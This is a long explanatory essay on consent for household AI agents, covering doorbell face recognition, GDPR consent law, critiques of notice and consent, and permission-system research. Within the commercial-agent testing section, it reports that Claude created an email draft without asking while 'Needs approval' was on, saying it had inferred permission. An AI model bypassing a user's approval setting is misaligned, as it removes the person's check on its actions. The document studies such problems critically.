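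Parents can decide whether a camera at home should recognize their own children, but they can't decide that for a neighbor's child who rings the bell. That child is too young to give informed consent, and the child's parents may not know about the camera. Sigwalt alleges that Ring has no adequate policy for collecting minors' face data. Texas made a similar allegation in a 2022 suit over Google's Nest Hub Max, a smart display with a camera. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Google for compiling Texans’ biometric data* (2022), the state alleged that the device analyzed the faces of children who stood in front of it out of curiosity. TechRadar's *Google sued for collecting biometric data without consent* reports Google's reply that face matching on the display was off by default. That reply addresses the concern for the family that owns the display, but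 a visiting child has no way of knowing whether the family turned face matching on.

Teenagers are a harder case because a 16-year-old can understand what a doorbell records and may object to it announcing when she comes home and with whom. Her parents can overrule her, as they can about a curfew, but they shouldn't then say she consented.

**Partners.** Someone who lives in the home can't avoid its devices by leaving early. Among the six stories, the husband's motion sensor produced the largest fall in acceptability, 1.5 points, even though respondents often dismissed motion sensors as harmless. The marriage may explain this, although the study can't separate the two, because only that story involved a couple and only that one involved a motion sensor. (The bedside camera fell just 0.2 points, probably because respondents had rated it so low to begin with.)

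In a relationship between equals, a partner can refuse face recognition, and the couple will argue about it or take the device down. Where one partner controls the other, refusing may be dangerous, and a camera that names everyone who arrives is useful to the controlling partner. A company can't tell from the settings page which kind of relationship a couple has. It could require each adult who lives in the home to approve face recognition from their own phone. This would help couples who are equals, but a controlling partner could force the approval or never tell the company that another adult lives there.

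### House rules and the visitor's veto

Hosts set rules for visitors, such as taking off their shoes or smoking outside, and guests aren't expected to overrule them. Several respondents reasoned about cameras in the same way. One pointed out that a bystander can leave if necessary, and another thought most people know about smart doorbells by now. If every visitor had to consent, any one of them, including a burglar, could disable a family's security system by refusing.

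The objection looks strong in a simple example. Suppose a household has 20 visitors a month, and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to face recognition. The chance that all 20 agree is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A rule that let any one visitor turn the feature off for everybody would leave such households without it in most months, even though nearly all their visitors would agree to it.

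Visitors could control their own faceprints without having a veto over the whole camera. If the camera named only the people who had agreed, the household in the example would still get personal alerts for about 19 of its 20 visitors. For everyone else, the owner would see "Person at Front Door", as before. The camera would still have to measure each face briefly to check for a match, then discard the measurements if there was none. Discarding them would end the storage of strangers' profiles for weeks or months, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to any scan, and it might not satisfy Illinois law.

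A camera that doesn't keep strangers' faces can't warn its owner that the same unknown man has come to the door three nights in a row. Some families may want face recognition mainly for that warning, and it is a serious argument for letting cameras store the faces of people who haven't agreed. But the man hasn't consented, whatever the owner accepted during setup, so the argument has to rest on security. It needs evidence that the feature prevents crime, and limits on what else the owner can do with the data.

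The comparison with house rules also fits some devices better than others. A guest who is asked to remove their shoes knows the rule, can decide whether to comply, and can put the shoes back on when leaving. A faceprint is invisible to the guest and can stay on a company's servers for months after the visit. Most people now know that doorbells record video, but a guest may not know that a particular one also stores faceprints. A host who says "the doorbell recognizes people, so tell me if you'd rather it didn't" is setting a traditional house rule, and can delete the profile of anyone who objects.

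## European consent rules and the critics of notice and consent

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers more than the faceprints and voiceprints that Illinois law protects. It applies to almost any information about an identifiable person, including a shopping list or a record of when the front door opened. Its definition of consent is the strictest in wide use, so Europe is a good test of whether a demanding legal definition is enough to make the acceptance of a household agent meaningful.

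### What the GDPR counts as consent

Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, which they give through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as the GDPR is formally called, adds four conditions:

- The company must be able to demonstrate that the person consented.
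- If the request is part of a longer document, it must stand apart from the rest and use plain language.
- The person may withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting.
- Anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a service depend on data that the service doesn't need.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, illustrates these conditions in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). In one example, a lifestyle app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which the app doesn't need. A user agrees, later withdraws her consent, and finds that the app now works only partly. The EDPB concludes that her consent was never valid and that the company must delete the data. In another example, a retailer asks customers for one consent to both its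 own marketing emails and the sharing of their details with other companies in its group. That consent is also invalid, because customers couldn't accept one purpose and refuse the other.

By this standard, Google's single switch for saving a family's requests and training AI models on them would be hard to defend as consent. But Google might not need consent, because the GDPR also allows companies to use data on other legal grounds.

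### The Planet49 judgment

In September 2013 the German company Planet49 ran a prize draw on a website called dein-macbook.de. Entrants typed in their name and address and saw two checkboxes. The first was empty and allowed sponsors to contact them with offers. Entrants had to tick it to take part. A link beside it opened a list of 57 companies, each with its own "Unsubscribe" link. If an entrant didn't unsubscribe from enough of them, Planet49 would choose up to 30 itself. The second box was already ticked and let Planet49 set cookies that recorded what the entrant looked at on advertisers' websites.

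A federation of consumer organisations sued Planet49. A Frankfurt appeal court sided with the company on the second box, reasoning that entrants would realise they could untick it and that the text was clear enough. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's top court, how to interpret the law.

In *Planet49* (2019), the CJEU held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. The court reasoned partly from the wording of the law, since an "indication" of someone's wishes implies that the person does something. It also found it practically impossible to establish whether someone who leaves a tick in place has agreed, because they may not have read the text or even noticed the box. In statistical terms, the tick would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that it is about as likely to be left in place whether or not the person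 agrees.

The court added that pressing the button to enter the draw was not consent to the cookies, because consent must relate to the specific data use. According to the CJEU's press release, *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019), a website must also tell users how long cookies last and whether other companies can read them. The judges did not decide whether Planet49 could require entrants to accept advertising, as it did with the first box, because the German court hadn't asked.

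*Planet49* rules out consent by leaving a preset unchanged. It does much less to prevent approval by habit, since a person who presses "accept" without reading has still acted. The Claude Code testers who approved dangerous commands all clicked a button to do so. A company can therefore respond to the judgment by replacing a pre-ticked box with a prompt that people accept without reading.

### When a company needs no consent

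Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data under the GDPR. For a household agent, the most important alternatives are contract and legitimate interests. (The others cover legal obligations, life-threatening emergencies and public tasks.)

A company may use a person's data when it needs the data to perform a contract with them. An online shop needs an address to deliver a parcel and card details to take payment. The EDPB considers consent the wrong basis in such cases. Asking for it would be slightly dishonest, because a customer who refused could not receive the parcel.

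In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU held that a company can rely on a contract to justify using data only if that use is "necessary", meaning objectively indispensable to the service. The court doubted that personalized content on a social network met that test.

The strict consent standard applies only when a company relies on consent, so a company that would struggle to meet it has a reason to choose another legal basis. One alternative is legitimate interests, under which the company weighs its own interest against the person's rights, and the person can object afterwards. For the user, this often works like an opt-out.

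### A European household that receives an upgrade

The EDPB adopted its guidelines on voice assistants in July 2021, before speakers ran on language models. The guidelines still address the main problem, because most phone assistants were already active by default, as Cuatrecasas' *New EU guidelines on voice assistants and data protection* (2021) notes. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board issues draft guidance on virtual voice assistants* explains that, under the draft, a company must identify a legal basis for each kind of data use rather than justify the whole assistant at once.

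Suppose a company upgrades a Lyon family's speaker to an AI agent after sending a notice that the family ignores. The table shows how the rules apply to what the agent might do next.

| Use of data | Likely legal basis | Can the company rely on the family's silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a spoken request | Contract | It needs no consent |
| Identifying family members by voice | Explicit consent | No |
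| Building a profile for advertising | Consent | No |
| Improving the company's AI models | Consent or legitimate interests | Only under legitimate interests, if its reasons outweigh the family's |

The first two rows follow Fox Rothschild's *EDPB issues draft guidelines on data protection aspects of voice assistants* (2021), which reports that contract may cover some uses while consent suits others, especially identification by voice. CMS's *EDPB Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants* adds that profiling for advertising requires consent, and that companies should delete accidental recordings as soon as they detect them. If a European version of Follow Up Mode mistook a remark at dinner for a request, the company would have to delete the recording once it detected the mistake.

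The family in Lyon thus has more protection than an American one against voice identification and advertising. But if someone asks the agent to book an oven repair, the company can probably use the family's address and card under the contract, without separate consent.

One weakness in this reasoning is that a company can rely on a contract only if there is one, and the family has done nothing to agree to a service that hires repairers. The terms they accepted years ago may allow new features, though. EU consumer law lets companies modify some digital services if the contract gives a valid reason and they inform customers clearly. Customers can usually leave free of charge if the change harms their use of the service more than slightly. Software sold as part of a speaker may fall under different rules, so the outcome could vary between products.

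An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, raises a similar doubt because it requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device. Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on virtual voice assistants* (2021) reports that the draft guidelines treated voice assistants as devices covered by this rule. The law makes an exception for a service that the user explicitly requested. A family that ignored a notice has not explicitly requested the new agent, although a company could argue that their first command to it counts as a request.

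Later changes of purpose are easier to assess. The EDPB gives the example of a cable television company that has consent to suggest films based on what subscribers watch. If the company later wants to let other companies use those viewing habits for advertising, it needs new consent. Google's decision to allow ads based on connected Gmail data looks similar, so Google would probably need new consent from users in Europe.

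### Notice and choice in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Under the prevailing approach, often called notice and choice, a company publishes its practices and treats people who keep using the service as having accepted them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, but much of its privacy work has been holding companies to their own promises. A company that accurately announces an upgrade therefore removes the most obvious ground for a complaint.

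California goes further by letting people opt out of the sale of their data, but most adults permit the sale if they do nothing. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes newer Californian rules for businesses that use AI to make significant decisions about people. These businesses must give notice beforehand, offer a working opt-out and explain on request what the system did. "Significant" refers to matters such as loans, jobs and housing, so the rules don't cover a household agent's choice of plumber.

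American law is stricter about recurring charges. Since 2010, a company selling subscriptions online has needed a customer's express informed consent before charging them under terms that treat silence as acceptance. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without such consent, and in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Alexa+ costs Prime members nothing extra, so this rule doesn't seem to apply to the upgrade, even though it gives households an agent they didn't request that can use their payment card.

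### The proposed changes in Europe

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. One of its aims was to limit "consent fatigue", according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. As of December 2026, the changes to consent are not law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, but final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has settled its own, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects only in February 2027. The campaign group noyb has analyzed more than 1,000 of the amendments that members of Parliament have tabled to the privacy rules (*Ranking*, 2026).

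| | Commission's proposal | Member states' position |
|---|---|---|
| A choice about tracking made once, in the browser | Websites must respect it | Dropped |
| Minimum wait before asking again after a refusal | Six months | Four months |
| Location of the cookie rules | Moved to the GDPR | Left in the ePrivacy Directive |
| Legitimate interests as a basis for developing and running AI | Written into the GDPR | Kept, with safeguards and a right to object |

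The browser setting was the most promising of these ideas, because it would have replaced thousands of hurried clicks with one decision. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, reports that the member states moved to delete it after intensive lobbying. Germany and France warned that it could harm European businesses, according to Rudl. A single setting also can't distinguish between a newspaper someone wants to support and a site they distrust. Civil society groups criticized parts of the Commission's approach as well. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy* (2026) objects that the proposal would create overlapping sets of rules with unclear boundaries.

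The member states would also require websites to let people refuse with one click. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists six purposes for which companies would need no consent, among them security, anonymous visitor counts and any service the user has expressly requested, "including its functions". A company could use that last phrase to argue that booking repairers is just another function of the assistant a family already has at home. Countries would have 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law, so even a quick agreement in 2027 would probably change little before 2029.

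The waiting period limits nagging less than it appears to. Suppose a household has a 90% chance of refusing each request, regardless of its earlier answers. If the company asks every four months for three years, it asks nine times, and the chance that the household refuses every time is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. With a six-month wait, the company asks six times, and the chance is about 53%. In either case, the company can keep asking until the household agrees. Real households may become more likely to refuse with repetition, or more likely to give in.

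The AI provision would probably affect household agents more. It would confirm that a company can develop and run AI systems on personal data without consent, as long as its interests outweigh the person's and the person can object. Cornelißen points out that many companies already rely on this argument, though its legality has been in dispute. Doing nothing would still not count as consent, but the company wouldn't need a household's consent for this purpose.

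### The time needed to read notices

Several scholars think notice and consent would fail even if notices were fair and refusing was easy. Their simplest objection is that people don't have time to read the notices.

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated how long it would take an American to read the policy of every website they visited in a year. They measured the policies of 75 popular sites and found a median length of about 2,500 words. At 250 words a minute, each takes ten minutes. They estimated from traffic data that a typical user visited 1,462 different sites a year:

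**1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year**

That is about 40 minutes every day. The estimate assumes that people read each policy in full once a year, and that less popular sites have policies as long as those of popular ones. It leaves out the time needed to compare sites or reread a policy that has changed. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but even a quarter of it would be more time than most people would spend reading policies.

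The calculation applies only partly to homes. A family with twelve connected products could read all their policies in two hours, which is not too much to ask before letting an agent into the house. But if the agent contacts three new firms a week, the family would need another 26 hours a year to read those firms' policies.

An AI agent could read privacy policies for people, which McDonald and Cranor could hardly have expected in 2008. A model can summarize a policy in seconds, so reading time may soon be a minor obstacle. But a family that relies on Amazon's agent to summarize Amazon's terms has to trust the company it is trying to assess.

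Shorter notices have their own problem, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the transparency paradox in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011). A notice that covers every use and exception is too long to read, while a summary leaves out details that might have changed the reader's mind. For example, "We share data with partners to provide the service" is easy to understand, but it doesn't name the partners, and a customer might object to one of them.

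### Small consents that add up

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Solove argues that people could read and understand every notice and still make poor decisions overall. Each request concerns one company and one purpose, but much of the harm comes from data that different companies collect over years and then combine. Nobody can judge that harm when deciding whether to share a single piece of data.

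Solove's argument works only if the pieces of data are more harmful together than apart, as Gemini's face tags and doorbell clips can be. If the risks simply add up, and each consent brings more benefit than risk, then a hundred such consents also bring more benefit than risk.

A hypothetical example shows how sensible decisions can produce a bad result. Suppose that each source of data a family connects to its agent provides $1 a month of convenience and carries no risk alone, but that every pair of sources creates 25 cents a month of risk. The second source adds 25 cents of risk. The fifth forms a pair with each of the four before it, so it adds $1 of risk and only breaks even. The tenth adds $2.25. Together, the ten sources give the family $10 a month of convenience, but their 45 pairs create $11.25 of risk.

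Better consent could fix part of this. Once a year, the agent might show the family everything it can reach and ask what to disconnect, which would let them judge all of its access together. That would not help with data held by companies the family has never dealt with, where Solove's argument is strongest.

### The norms of the setting

Nissenbaum's main objection is that consent is often the wrong test. Under her theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Consent is only one of the possible terms. A doctor may discuss a patient's symptoms with a colleague in confidence, and a school may have to report suspected abuse whether or not anyone agrees.

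A nanny who knows that the doorbell records her arrival probably expects her employers to see the footage. If a company passed that footage to an insurer or to her next employer, it would break the norms of domestic work, even if she had once accepted terms that mentioned "partners". Contextual integrity explains why this would be wrong, however carefully she read the terms. It also explains why a courier can accept being seen on a doorstep but object to a company storing her faceprint for six months.

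Established norms are hard to apply to household agents because the agents are new and people disagree about them. Some parents consider a camera in a child's bedroom responsible, and others find it creepy. There may be no settled norm at all for a speaker that stores dinner conversations. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt but accepts a new practice if it better serves the values and purposes of the setting, so someone still has to decide whether it does.

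### Consent that exposes other people

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, argue that information a few people consent to share can reveal things about everyone else. They call this the "tyranny of the minority". One of their examples is the American retailer Target, which studied the purchases of customers who had told it they were expecting a baby. It could then use other customers' purchases to estimate which of them were pregnant, even though they had not told it.

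The same could happen with household data. Suppose that 5% of households let a company study their lighting, heating and speech records, and some of them mention a new baby. The company might find that lights at 3 a.m. and a warmer nursery predict a birth. It could then look for that pattern in the records it needs anyway to run the lights in the other 95% of homes, so refusing to take part in the study would not protect those households.

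The GDPR gives families partial protection. An inference about an identifiable family is personal data too, so the company needs a legal basis for making it. But a family that never learns of the inference will find this requirement hard to enforce.

People also expose other people's information more directly, by connecting a calendar containing friends' names or pointing a camera at the gate. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it does not cover a family's own address book. In 2014 the CJEU refused that exemption to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public footpath.

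### The case for keeping consent

The best reason to keep consent is that people want different things. Someone who can't easily leave their bed may gladly let an agent listen all day in return for control of the doors and lights, while their neighbour may refuse the same agent under any terms. A regulator who banned constant listening would take a valuable option away from the first person, and a company that decided for both would probably choose whatever earned it more money. Solove's "consent dilemma" is that consent often fails to give people real control, while the alternatives can deny them the freedom to choose.

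Defenders can also show that rules have improved some interfaces. In January 2022, France's data protection regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Google began offering Europeans a "Reject all" button that spring. Visitors to the website that carries *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU's press release about the member states' position, can either accept all cookies or accept only the necessary ones, each with one click.

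A well-designed consent button is useful only if the company honors the user's choice. ITPro reports that 56% of large websites in Europe kept tracking people who had rejected cookies, and that 87% of those in the United States ignored opt-out signals. These figures suggest that enforcement is a larger problem than design on many sites. They don't prove that European rules work better, because the two figures measure different things.

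Critics could fairly reply that users who consent still depend on other people's judgment, because a company decides what to ask, what to preset and what to leave out before the user sees anything. Barocas and Nissenbaum compare this with medicine, where patients sign forms they only partly understand. That is tolerable because doctors have duties that no form removes, and the patient's signature waives only a few specific protections. On this view consent can remain, provided that companies must protect the household whatever its members click, for example through a duty of loyalty or private settings by default.

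### From data to actions

The GDPR regulates what a company does with personal data. It doesn't determine whether an agent had permission to hire a plumber. Some criticisms of notice and consent become stronger when an agent acts, but others become weaker.

Lack of time to read matters less when a person approves a single action. A request to pay a plumber takes seconds to read, and the person usually learns soon afterwards whether approving it was a mistake. Consent can therefore work better for single actions than for data, where harm may come years later from a company the person has never heard of. This advantage disappears when a person authorizes a class of actions in advance.

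Solove's argument about accumulation is considerably stronger when applied to agents. Combined data does harm when somebody uses it, but an agent can combine two permissions and act on the result at once. ITPro gives a business example in which an agent has permission to read customer records and to write to a marketing system. If it moves a customer's details from one to the other, it uses them in a way the customer never agreed to. At home, an agent with permission to read messages and unlock the door could let in a stranger who writes that he is the electrician.

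One person's consent to an agent can also have more serious effects on others, and it exposes them directly rather than through the statistical inference Barocas and Nissenbaum described. If one tenant allows the agent to open the front door, it can let somebody in while another tenant is asleep.

Nissenbaum's approach may be easier to apply to actions. Societies have had centuries to develop rules about who may spend another person's money or open their door, and many of those rules are already law. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) explains how European agency law would treat a purchase by an AI agent. The software has no legal personality, so it can't consent. The user is bound only if the purchase falls within the authority they gave. If the agent exceeds clear instructions, the user generally doesn't have to honour the deal, and any claim shifts towards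 the company that supplied the agent. The exception is apparent authority, which protects a seller who reasonably believed that the agent had permission.

That rule is more useful than a privacy notice, because it makes the limits of the permission matter after something goes wrong. But it works best when someone gave clear instructions. The family in Lyon gave none, so a court would have to decide what authority, if any, the ignored notice gave the agent. The family would argue that it gave none, while the repairer would point out that the agent had the right name, address and card. In a shared home, the court might also have to decide whose agent it was.

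## Permission systems built for AI agents

A household can prevent some disputes about its agent's authority by giving clear instructions, but an instruction that is clear to a neighbour can leave a lot open for software. Suppose a parent tells the agent, "Let the plumber in on Tuesday and pay him." The agent has to work out which plumber, which door, during what hours, how much to pay, and whether to pay at all if the tap still drips. It also needs access to the lock and a payment account. If the household granted both in one broad acceptance, the agent has that access all the time, not just for Tuesday's visit.

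Researchers have designed software that could give an agent permission for only the plumber's visit. Nearly all of it controls access to email, files and online services, so the visit can illustrate how the designs would work in a home, but it can't show how well they would work there.

### From an instruction to an enforced rule

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 of these designs and tried out five commercial agents. They included only designs in which permissions can differ between users. A rule that a company sets for everyone, such as sending passport details only to recognised airlines, would frustrate someone who books through a small travel agency and be too loose for someone who never wants those details sent.

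Each design needs a way for the person to state a policy, a way to turn the policy into rules, and a way to enforce the rules when the agent acts. The designs vary a lot in how much work the person has to do.

| How the person states the policy | For the plumber | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, because software predicts the rules | The original request and nothing more | 5 |
| In ordinary language | "Let him in between 2 and 5, and pay up to $250" | 6 |
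| By choosing from a fixed list | Front door: always, once or never | 5 |
| By labelling information | Alarm code: private | 3 |
| By filling in structured rules | Door, person, day, hours, amount | 2 |
| By writing program code | A short program for the visit | 1 |

(One design offers two of these methods, so the numbers add up to 22.)

When a person chooses a permission from a fixed list, the system can use that choice directly as a rule. A permission given in ordinary language must be translated into a rule, usually by a language model, which might turn "on Tuesday" into "every Tuesday". If the person states no rules, a model guesses them from the request and its context. It might reasonably guess that a plumber needs access through the front door for an hour or two.

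Twelve of the 21 designs enforce their rules predictably, using ordinary program code and sometimes questions to the user. If a plumber is allowed in during certain hours, the code checks the time and unlocks the door only within those hours, so the same facts always give the same result. Some other designs have a language model judge whether each action complies. A model might deal more sensibly with a plumber who arrives ten minutes early, but it may also judge the same case differently next time, and a text message from somebody pretending to be the plumber could mislead it.

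Predictable enforcement can still be wrong. If the translation produced "every Tuesday", the code would reliably open the door to the plumber every week.

### Three aims that no design combined

Michael and Roesner found that designers mostly pursued three aims. Twelve designs tried to reduce the user's effort, and twelve had predictable enforcement. Eleven based their rules on formal methods, which give each rule an exact meaning that software can check. Of the twelve low-effort designs, five also had predictable enforcement and two others had formal rules, but none combined all three.

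The likely reason is that formal rules must specify details that ordinary speech leaves out, such as which hours "Tuesday" covers and how much "pay him" allows. If the parent has to fill in these details, the system is no longer low-effort. A language model can fill them in instead, but then the parent can't be sure what the resulting rule will be.

Michael and Roesner nonetheless think a design could achieve all three aims, since several already achieve two. *AC4A* (2026) describes one of the closest to this goal. A user can ask in plain words for the agent to see July in their calendar, and a language model converts the request into a permission that the user can check and edit. However, Michael and Roesner note that the design lacks a fully defined formal system and relies on the makers of outside tools to enforce the rules. Another design, Prudentia, has formal rules and predictable enforcement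 but relies on asking the user frequent questions.

The checking step in AC4A is probably more useful to a family than the formal methods are. A parent who saw "The plumber may open the front door every Tuesday" would notice the mistake at once. But it also gives people one more thing to read, and someone in a hurry may approve it without reading it.

People in a household also need to be able to change their minds about a permission. If the plumber cancels on Tuesday morning, for example, the parent should be able to withdraw the permission immediately. Only six of the 21 designs clearly let users change or revoke permissions, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

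### What the commercial agents did

The commercial agents did better at letting users change permissions, but worse at most other things. Michael and Roesner tested the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a web browser, and Claude Cowork and Codex, which work on a user's computer. They ran the main tests in May and June 2026, and the companies may have changed their products since.

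Most of the agents asked for approval often. The ChatGPT chatbot asked about every action that a permission covered and did not let users approve any in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, however, had no permission settings for the browser and opened Gmail without asking.

Claude offered a setting called "Needs approval", but researchers found that it created an email draft without asking while the setting was on. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, and the inference was arguably sensible. But a parent who sets the front door to "needs approval" wants to be asked when somebody is standing outside, and an agent that inferred permission from an earlier request would remove that check.

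Claude Cowork had a less visible problem. A new session started without the permissions from earlier ones, but an old session kept its permissions if the user reopened it. In a home, an agent that was allowed to unlock the door for a plumber could still unlock it a year later if the user reopened that conversation.

### Predicting the household's answer

One of the 21 designs tries to spare people most questions by learning how they would answer. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans for a vignette study in which they imagined training a futuristic personal assistant. In 20 of the questions, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as passport details with a travel service. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never".

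The researchers then built a permission assistant that combines two kinds of evidence. A language model uses the person's earlier answers, along with details such as their age group and how much they say they value privacy. A second program uses the choices of people who gave similar answers, much as a film service recommends what similar viewers liked.

The assistant predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no record of a person's earlier decisions and 77.7% with a record from one to four requests. It covers only data sharing, so it might determine whether a plumber receives the family's phone number, but not whether he is allowed into the home.

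A household agent that made 40 such decisions a day at 85.1% accuracy would get about six wrong. If the household's wishes had the same mix as the answers in the test, about two would be wrong grants, where the agent shares something the household would have kept private, and the other four would be wrong refusals.

The kind of error matters more than the number of errors. If the agent wrongly withholds the phone number, the plumber can ring the doorbell, but if it wrongly gives him the alarm code, the household has to change the code. Wrong refusals can also do harm, since a plumber who can't get the address may leave while the pipe is still leaking. But the household usually finds out about a refusal, and may never learn that the agent shared information.

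A program that always said yes would be right 69.3% of the time on the test data, where 5,244 of 7,563 answers were permissions. That is slightly better than the assistant's 66.9% without any history. But in 40 decisions, the always-yes program would make about 12 wrong grants, compared with about 4 for the assistant, so the assistant would be much safer despite making more errors overall.

Wu and colleagues could raise accuracy to 94.4% by acting only on the assistant's high-confidence predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests.

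| 40 decisions a day | Predict everything | Predict only when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the assistant | 40 | about 10 |
| Left to the household | 0 | about 30 |
| Errors by the assistant | about 6 a day | about 1 every two days |

The confident version is much more accurate, but 30 questions a day would still exhaust most families.

The headline accuracy figure also comes from fairly easy cases. The researchers tested the assistant only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of the total, so the test didn't cover cases that people wanted to judge each time. Accuracy also varied between people. The assistant predicted every answer correctly for 12.7% of users, but averaged 69.7% for the fifth of users whose answers it predicted worst.

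Accuracy was 80.1% on the smart home questions, where the only smart home tool was lighting control, and 59.1% for payment method details. The assistant refused to share those details in 87.5% of the cases where people would have allowed it, so it would probably protect a family's card but also block payments the family wanted to make, such as a plumber's bill.

People seem to like an agent that asks only about sensitive matters. *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 450 people used an agent that wrote messages for them in a group discussion. Participants felt more in control when the agent sent most messages itself but asked before sending any it judged sensitive. This finding concerns how participants felt, not how well they were protected, and the two can differ, as they did in Yan's study.

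### Learning the habit instead of the preference

The researchers use people's clicks both to train a permission assistant and to judge its accuracy. If people click out of habit, the assistant will learn the habit and be rated accurate for reproducing it.

In an invented example, an agent makes 100 requests, of which the household wants 70. In the first week, a parent reads them all, approves the 70 and refuses 25 of the 30 unwanted ones. A year later, the parent is tired of prompts and refuses only 5 of the 30. An assistant that predicted the later answers with 100% accuracy would approve 25 of the 30 unwanted requests.

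People's answers do seem to drift in this way. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that as people reviewed code written by AI agents, their approvals rose and their comments fell by 28%. The reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, but growing trust should not by itself make people inspect less, and the paper concludes that the drop is too large to be entirely rational. It is unknown whether families behave the same way.

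Wu and colleagues' data have a related problem, because participants often misjudged what a task required. They shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the tool needed it, compared with about 38% when they recognised that it didn't. An assistant trained on answers based on that mistaken belief would learn to repeat the mistake.

The error can then reinforce itself, because once the assistant approves requests without asking, the parent sees fewer of them and has fewer chances to refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also raises the possibility that an agent's messages become more confident and easier to skim as its user tires, which would weaken oversight further. It proposes monitoring for this pattern and flagging approvals that people seem to have given without thought.

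An assistant could also give refusals more weight than approvals, and occasionally ask about a request it was ready to grant, to check whether the answer has changed. Yan suggests using repeated approvals only to propose a narrow rule, which the person then confirms. After several visits from the same plumber, the agent might offer to admit him for booked appointments while still asking about strangers. The parent might confirm this rule out of habit too, but the household could at least read it and delete it. None of these remedies has been tested in homes.

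### Access for one door and one afternoon

The alternative to predicting the parent's answer is to write a permission for Tuesday's visit. A careful permission could have eight parts. Researchers have tested some of them, and the rest are only proposals.

| Part | For the plumber | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Least access | Front door and one payment | Tests with software tools |
| Expiry | Door access ends at 5 p.m. on Tuesday | Proposal for household agents |
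| Spending limit | $250 in total | Simulations |
| Approval of the plan | One review on Monday, one question before payment | Studies of software agents |
| Actions always refused | Sharing the alarm code | Tests with software tools |
| A second adult | Agreement of whoever will be at home | Proposal |
| Readable log | Entry, departure and payment | Prototype tested on loans |
| Undo | One hour to cancel the payment | Proposal |

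Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why agents seldom follow it. An agent can typically use all its tools whether or not the task needs them. A developer can write the access rules for ordinary software in advance, but an agent's task comes only from the typed request of a user who may know nothing about security.

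*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested ConLeash, a program that checks an agent's requests against boundaries the user has approved. If an agent wants to email a brochure, the user can let it send files from one folder to one recipient, instead of allowing all future emails. ConLeash then allows later requests within that boundary without a prompt and asks the user about any outside it. A similar boundary for a plumber would allow access through the front door on Tuesday afternoon but not to the garage.

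On 984 recorded sequences of agent actions, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless actions and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such actions (95.5%). The researchers also compared it with ordinary "always allow" buttons in a study of 16 people. Participants gave lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit them, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. People evidently found the limits usable, but the study was too small to settle whether they chose the right ones.

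*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing a permission system in a home. It gives the agent only handwritten tools and aims to let the resident grant or revoke access instantly. The test used simulated devices and some real ones, such as a light, but deliberately left out anything critical, so such limits remain untested on a front door.

Limiting access to what a job requires is inconvenient whenever the job changes. If the plumber finds he needs the valve in the garage, somebody has to extend the permission while he waits.

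An expiry time limits how long the agent has access, which is separate from limiting what it can access. The AC4A permission for July restricts which part of the calendar the agent can read, but ending the agent's access on July 31 would require a separate limit. The plumber's visit requires both kinds of limit. The door permission should end on Tuesday at 5 p.m., whereas the payment permission may need to last until Friday in case the invoice comes late. Many smart locks already accept temporary codes for visitors, so the idea is familiar. The drawback is that a plumber who is delayed by traffic and arrives at 5:20 will find the door locked.

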